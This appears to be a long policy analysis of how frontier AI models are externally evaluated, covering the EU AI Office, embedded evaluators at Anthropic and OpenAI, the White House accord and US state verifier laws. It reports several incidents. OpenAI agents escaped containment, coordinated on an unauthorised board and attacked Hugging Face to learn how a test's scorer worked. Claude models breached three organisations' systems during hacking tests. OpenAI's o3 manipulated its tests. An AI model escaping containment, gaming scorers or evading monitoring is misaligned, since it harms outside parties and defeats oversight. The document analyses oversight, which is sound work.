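The AI Office has its own technical staff and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A scientific panel also helps it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June. Most work at universities. Members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

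By a simple majority, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to a formal evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information from a company. The Commission still decides whether to send the request.

One member of the panel, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped to lead the drafting of the Code. His knowledge is useful, but his membership also means that the panel advises on enforcing rules that at least one of its members helped to write.

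The Commission can also bring in private testers. It can select them through a public call, which may produce a standing list, or hire them under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers directly.

These testers must be independent of all AI companies, including those whose models they are not testing. The Commission judges this by considering shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. METR might be a difficult case because it receives free computing credits from AI companies. Testers must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment, and the company whose model is being tested can object to the Commission's choice.

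A recent contract with an AI company does not automatically disqualify a tester, though. The regulation also sets no waiting period after the appointment ends, so a firm could test a model for the Commission and start working for its developer the following month, as long as it kept what it had learned secret. By contrast, the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's file must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor within three years after an investigation. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues proposed for auditors would deal with the problem more directly.

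### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it requested information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered outside evaluation, and the Commission sent guidance on how to carry it out.

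The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed to the new questions. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether the incident had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

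If the companies' answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds for a formal evaluation. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened one, or that the Commission had used these powers to fine a company or restrict a model. This may be because the powers were only four months old and the Commission describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice".

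The companies may also have a legal defence. Constantin reports that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers models in testing, which is when the incidents happened. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official says they apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

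This dispute also affects ordinary capability evaluations, which are most useful before a release, when a worrying result can still change the company's plans. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the AI Office can force a company to hand over a model only after its release. But some parts of the law clearly apply earlier. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and the Commission can use its emergency power to stop a model from reaching the market. The courts may have to decide whether the power to evaluate models also applies before release.

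### Does legal power make the AI Office credible?

When an evaluator can compel access, no one has reason to suspect it of going easy on a company to keep that access. The AI Office's verdicts are also more legitimate because companies have a right to reply and can challenge them before judges whom the Commission does not control.

But legal power does not guarantee that the AI Office can test models well. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen has acknowledged that evaluating these models takes much expertise and time. The AI Office ran models in one of the international joint tests, but it does not yet have a public record of testing comparable to the British institute's.

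Until the AI Office does more testing, it has to rely largely on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. The groups want stricter enforcement in general, but they are right on this point, because fines for misleading answers won't deter companies if the AI Office can't tell which answers are misleading.

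Most of the leading developers are American, which limits the AI Office's power in practice. A company could keep its newest model out of Europe to avoid an evaluation, though it would lose European customers. A US government order to keep a model from foreign testers, like the one reported in September, would force the company to defy either the US government or the AI Office.

The Commission is also under political pressure. In September 2025 it was considering a "stop the clock" delay to the Act, which Virkkunen opposed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the Commission has a reason to be lenient even when the evidence is strong, because it wants an international agreement on AI, and a large fine on an American company could make the US government less willing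 to join.

The Commission also has a reason to be harsh. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models faster so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones. An American company could therefore ask whether a penalty was meant to protect the public or to help a European competitor. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it cannot answer that question by pointing to its independence, as the OBR can when accused of helping the British government.

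The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Most of its disclosure provisions concern companies' secrets and companies' right to see the case against them. If the AI Office tested a model and found nothing wrong, the public might never learn which tests it had run. The Commission could publish a summary of each evaluation, including the methods, the access it had and the reasons for its conclusion. Confidentiality need not prevent this, because the regulation already lets the Commission demand versions of companies' documents with the secrets removed.

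## Private evaluators inside AI companies and the White House accord

The European Commission can demand whatever access to a model a company's own employees have. In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR much of that access. A month later, OpenAI let in four outside groups on narrower terms. These embedded evaluators work inside a company and use its internal systems. They do some capability testing, but much of their work is closer to auditing. They check a company's claims that its models behave as intended and that its safeguards would catch them if they didn't.

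### Early access to unreleased models

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) and the versions it was considering for release. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, tests how well models can hack.

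Outside evaluators used their own methods, but the company decided how much time they had for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, o1. METR expected that it could have gotten higher scores from o3 with more work. Even in the time it had, METR caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

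Evaluators got deeper access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. It said that, apart from exceptions it listed, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can tell whether the editing mattered without seeing what was removed.

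When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages that the public could not see and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore had more information than other outside critics when it published its criticism of the report, but only what Anthropic chose to share.

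### METR's report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack.

METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

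METR depends on OpenAI for access to its models and still published an embarrassing account of the company's failure. But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, since Hugging Face had announced the breach in July. OpenAI published its own report the same day as METR. A harder test of an evaluator's independence would be a serious problem that nobody outside the company knows about.

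The investigators were also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. To read every message, each of the three would have had to read about 3,900 a day. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details. The investigators' message counts are probably more reliable than their account of the motive, because software can count messages without understanding them.

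### The tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside firm's test environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had run the tests with Irregular. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic uses only internally. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

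Agents also attacked outsiders in the British institute's exercise, which went wrong in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. Responsibility is harder to assign when one firm builds the test environment and another supplies the model, because each may assume the other has checked the internet connection. A contract could name the firm that must check the connection and the person who must watch the test.

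Anthropic deserves credit for searching for cases, and it encouraged other companies to do the same. But no rule required it to search, and the public must rely on Anthropic's word that there were only three cases.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

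Earlier in the negotiations, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, but a secret about how a company trained a model may also be the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

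Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when a question requires them.

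Other evaluators have less access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three levels:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove some information | None announced |
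| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can block publication of the review, and afterward it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please Anthropic during the review. Anthropic understandably wants to see how a new evaluator works before trusting it, but it could put the conditions for more access and freedom in writing so that they don't depend on how favorable the first review is.

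At the highest level, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

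Even narrow categories of redaction can cover a lot of material. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up was heavily redacted, so readers learned METR's conclusion but could not check it against the redacted evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot refuse them. Anthropic chose METR, whose only power is to publish what it finds.

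In September, Anthropic had announced a different kind of partner, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that each company expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for such evaluations. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or at least 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt its main business even if Anthropic did not object.

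### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added, "talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

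Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang did not describe a similar conversation, but warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

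OpenAI gives a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their public letter. OpenAI also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

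Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain a secret incident to outside investigators could easily break a confidentiality rule, especially if nobody has defined what the investigators may know. Anthropic's short list of forbidden subjects is better in this respect, because employees can read it before they speak.

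The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. However, other employees may now tell evaluators less, and nobody can measure what they leave out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements with METR's at Anthropic:

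| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Questions | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
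| Conversations with staff | Open, except on listed subjects | Freely only with staff OpenAI has approved | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but removals in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | The same, and no results on internal-only models |
| Payment | METR takes no cash from AI companies | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

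In all three cases, the evaluators run their own tests and judge the results, while the company controls access and decides how to respond to the findings. OpenAI has more influence than Anthropic over the questions evaluators investigate, because it agrees on a narrower subject with each group.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is also narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor its models. It acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

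Goodfire has a different role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the company down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but it is not an obvious choice to give the public an independent verdict on a client that reportedly tried to buy it.

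In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Altman had promised to match Anthropic. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, but Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because people outside OpenAI can test released models themselves but have no other way to learn about unreleased ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives, but the public will not see the evidence it acts on.

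Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research may publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But a conversation would be most valuable when a worried employee knows about a problem that no document records yet.

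Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics reposted the NPR report as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the company's power to set different terms for each group.

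### The White House accord

OpenAI says these assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the one-page agreement on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking and biological and chemical threats.
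2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what such an auditor must test, or what anyone must publish. A company could therefore meet its commitment by hiring a friendly firm, giving it a narrow question and keeping the report secret. An arrangement like Goodfire's might count, and so might one like METR's at Anthropic, although the public would learn very different amounts from the two.

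Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises another risk, that a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside review of the auditors' work. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from rules that favour established auditors. Her objection is still sound, because S&P and Moody's also had professional staff and written methods.

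It is equally unclear what should happen after a bad report. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord does not require it to delay a release or tell the government. The directors have a duty to the company's shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. If the directors do nothing, the public may never learn about the warning.

On 3 December administration officials met the companies and agreed some dates, which The Standard lists from a White House statement:

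- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should "aim to" meet to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor and agree on access. Anthropic and METR had worked together for a year before METR began working inside the company. A company that had not started by early December would be tempted to hire whichever auditor was available and leave the scope for later. The White House could reduce this risk by asking each company to publish its contract terms, as Transluce did, as well as the auditor's name.

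### Small teams, lost access, job moves and donors

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to miss whatever it has no time to read. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the researchers' access as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

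They could both be right. Six people don't need to read everything if the company can't predict what they will read. The backchecks in Gujarat also covered only a sample. But spot checks work best on common faults. A team that examines a tenth of a company's training runs has only a one in ten chance of seeing a problem that occurred in a single run, so Krell's suggestion that the team should grow as the models become more capable is sensible.

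None of these evaluators has a legal right to stay. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce must write its first report while negotiating the next assessment. Publishing its list of refused requests will make refusals more embarrassing for OpenAI but cannot prevent them. Anthropic has made a more open-ended commitment, and withdrawing it would attract a lot of attention, but a company might accept that if the alternative were a report that stopped it from selling its best model.

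Staff who move between evaluators and companies cause two problems. The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. The public should worry that an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at the company will write a gentler report. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which can help with both. Anthropic and METR also keep the embedded team's work separate from METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects.

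Some precautions against leaks would make the evaluations worse. According to Reuters, one proposal in the October negotiations was for company employees to watch the embedded teams at work. An employee with a complaint would be less likely to approach evaluators with a manager's colleague in the room. Another proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would make comparisons like METR's early 2026 study of four companies much harder.

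The philanthropies that fund METR may have their own bias. Donors to research on AI risks generally think the risks are serious, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might struggle to raise money. METR's cautious verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence against a strong bias, since one way of scoring the results would have supported a much more alarming headline. Donors may influence which subjects METR studies more than what it finds, and influence over the choice of subjects is harder for outsiders to see.

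A common fund would reduce evaluators' dependence on both donors and individual companies. If each of the six companies that signed the accord paid in $10 million a year, the fund would have six times the budget of the US testing centre. Somebody other than the companies would then have to decide which evaluators were qualified.

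## State-licensed private verifiers: California, Illinois and the federal bills

In 2026 three American states passed laws on outside checks of AI companies. California and Connecticut will officially approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. Illinois will require the largest AI companies to hire an auditor every year.

### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides which outcomes it wants, for example that AI models must not help amateurs make dangerous viruses. It then licenses private regulators and requires companies to hire one. The private regulators work out how to achieve the outcomes and compete for customers. The government supervises them and can withdraw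 the licence of any that fails.

Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid the weaknesses of both government rules and self-regulation. Governments write rules slowly and struggle to hire people who understand the technology, while a company that regulates itself has little reason to be strict. Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better tests.

But the government has to be able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes. With rare catastrophes, a careless regulator and a careful one could both have a clean record for years, so the government would have to judge their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped private regulators would provide.

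### California

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate private verifiers as independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't guarantee them customers. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use.

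No company has to hire an IVO. One that does can choose which one and pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The law does not require anyone to publish what an IVO finds. An IVO that breaks the rules can lose its designation.

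A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency will publish a register and take complaints from the public. It can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

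An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. This is much weaker than the waiting period Brundage and colleagues wanted.

### Illinois

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

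No agency licenses these auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only that an auditor be competent, have access to experts in AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but, as in California, cannot make the payment depend on the result.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks, which require the developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it could set one too high for any model to reach, and the auditor might still find that it had complied. The law does not require the auditor to test a model, but an audit could reveal that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run, which outsiders would otherwise have trouble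 discovering.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of the redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted copy. An attorney general who suspects that the redacted passages describe a violation would need another legal means of getting them.

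Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $3 million per violation, according to the Daily Herald. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 40 minutes. The European Union's maximum fine for a company of that size is hundreds of times higher.

Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with support from AI companies. The companies may simply have wanted clear rules, but the bill also required little of those that already wrote safety frameworks and worked with outside evaluators.

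### Connecticut and the federal proposals

Connecticut is starting with a voluntary pilot in which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful there.

Two proposals in Congress would make assessments compulsory nationwide:

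| Measure | Status | Who approves the assessors | Who must be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Became law in July 2026 | Nobody | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Became law in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly CAISI | Large developers, twice a year |
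| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Commerce Department | The largest developers, twice a year |

California will approve verifiers, but developers won't have to use them. Illinois will require developers to be audited and has no approval process for the auditors. An Illinois developer could choose an IVO designated by California, but it doesn't have to, and California may not have designated any when the first Illinois audits fall due. The federal proposals are closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market because they would license verifiers and require developers to use them.

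Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June, and it was still a discussion draft in October. Developers would hire the licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) themselves, according to DLA Piper (2026). Kalkar and colleagues say the draft would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act is a formal bill, but it faces the same January deadline as the American AI Security Act.

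Both proposals also rely on the federal testing centre, which would license IVOs under the first and develop evaluation standards under the second. The centre would need much more money and staff than it has now to do either job well.

If Congress passes an audit requirement, Illinois can accept it in place of its own, provided the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. This would spare companies a second, similar audit. It also gives them a reason to prefer a federal law just strict enough to qualify.

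### How a levy could pay the verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing and paying their own verifiers. Under their plan, the law would require companies to pay into a common fund. One public or non-profit body would decide which IVOs are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would pay the qualified IVOs and assign them to companies.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose four AI companies have a combined revenue of $100 billion, and the law sets a levy of 0.06% to raise $60 million a year.

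1. **Collection.** The companies pay in advance. The largest, with revenue of $60 billion, pays $36 million. The others have revenues of $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion, and pay $18 million, $5.4 million and $600,000.
2. **Budget.** The administrator sets aside $40 million for assessments and $8 million for repeat tests and incidents. It spends the other $12 million on developing methods, helping new verifiers, reporting to the public and running the fund.
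3. **Assignment.** The smallest company has a new model that needs an assessment. Three IVOs submit plans, priced at $1.5 million, $2 million and $2.5 million. A committee rejects the cheapest because the team has no biologists, and chooses the $2 million plan. The company can object to the IVO if it has evidence of a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot pick another.
4. **Payment.** The IVO receives $500,000 when it has collected its data, $500,000 when it delivers its evidence and $1 million when it submits its report. It gets the same amount whether it finds the model safe or dangerous.
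5. **Repeat tests.** The administrator spends $200,000 from the reserve on having a second IVO rerun some of the tests. Neither the company nor the first IVO can prevent this.

The smallest company pays a $600,000 levy for a $2 million assessment, and its larger competitors cover the rest, which they might consider unfair. Kalkar and colleagues would also base fees on how much work a company's models require, which would reduce the subsidy.

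The fund could run short if companies release models often. Kalkar and colleagues say leading AI companies each release one about every two months on average. At that rate, four companies would need 24 assessments a year, but $40 million pays for only 20 at $2 million each. The administrator would have to raise the levy or exempt minor updates.

The precedents for this plan are imperfect. American public companies must pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which uses it to inspect auditors, but the companies still hire and pay their auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund reviews, but a public regulator does the reviewing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer example because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors paid from a central pool reported pollution more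 honestly, is the best evidence that such an arrangement can change what assessors report.

A common fund also creates a new dependence, because an IVO that gets nearly all its income from the fund has a reason to please the fund's administrator. A government that wanted favourable reports could then pressure the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and outside approval of the fund's budget. The administrator also wouldn't see the findings, so it could not easily reward verifiers for reaching the conclusions it wanted.

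California and Illinois did not create such a fund. But Illinois will charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering its law, so it will already have a way to collect money for one.

The table compares the two state laws with Kalkar and colleagues' plan:

| Power | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Kalkar and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The company and its IVO | The legislature, but the developer sets its own risk thresholds | The IVO, within limits set by law and approved standards |
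| Controlling access | The company | The developer, which must provide necessary materials | The IVO sets out what it needs, the licensing body checks the request, and an arbitrator settles any objection from the company |
| Running the tests | The IVO, chosen by the company | The developer runs its own, and an auditor it chooses checks compliance | The IVO, assigned by the fund |
| Judging the results | The IVO | The auditor, on compliance | The IVO, with a panel for disputes |
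| Publishing or acting | No duty to publish findings | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general can seek penalties | The IVO issues a public statement, and regulators or courts decide what to do |

### Will verifiers compete to be lenient?

If companies choose their verifiers, they can hire the most lenient one. The California and Illinois bans on tying payment to the result do not solve this, because a company can decline to rehire a verifier whose report it disliked. Credit rating agencies had the same problem, even though investors relied on their reputations.

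Supporters of licensing can reply that a lenient verifier risks losing its licence and therefore its whole business. This threat works only if the licensing body can detect leniency and is willing to revoke the licence. If there were only a few qualified verifiers, the body might hesitate to remove one, especially if companies needed them to meet a legal deadline. Kalkar and colleagues say the current pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors.

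They propose that the licensing body review a random sample of each IVO's work, along with the most consequential assessments and any that attract credible complaints. They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which test their staff with simulated cases mixed into ordinary work.

An examiner could test an IVO by training an AI model to have a dangerous skill that appears only under certain conditions, then sending the model to the IVO as an ordinary assignment. If the IVO reported that the model was safe, the examiner would know the report was wrong. This would help with the hardest problem in capability evaluation, which is that there is usually no way to check a finding of safety. But an IVO that finds planted skills may still miss skills that nobody planted, which could be harder to detect.

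### What would they verify against?

Verifiers need standards, and AI evaluation has few settled ones. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and public distrust of them. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not say which ones apply to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

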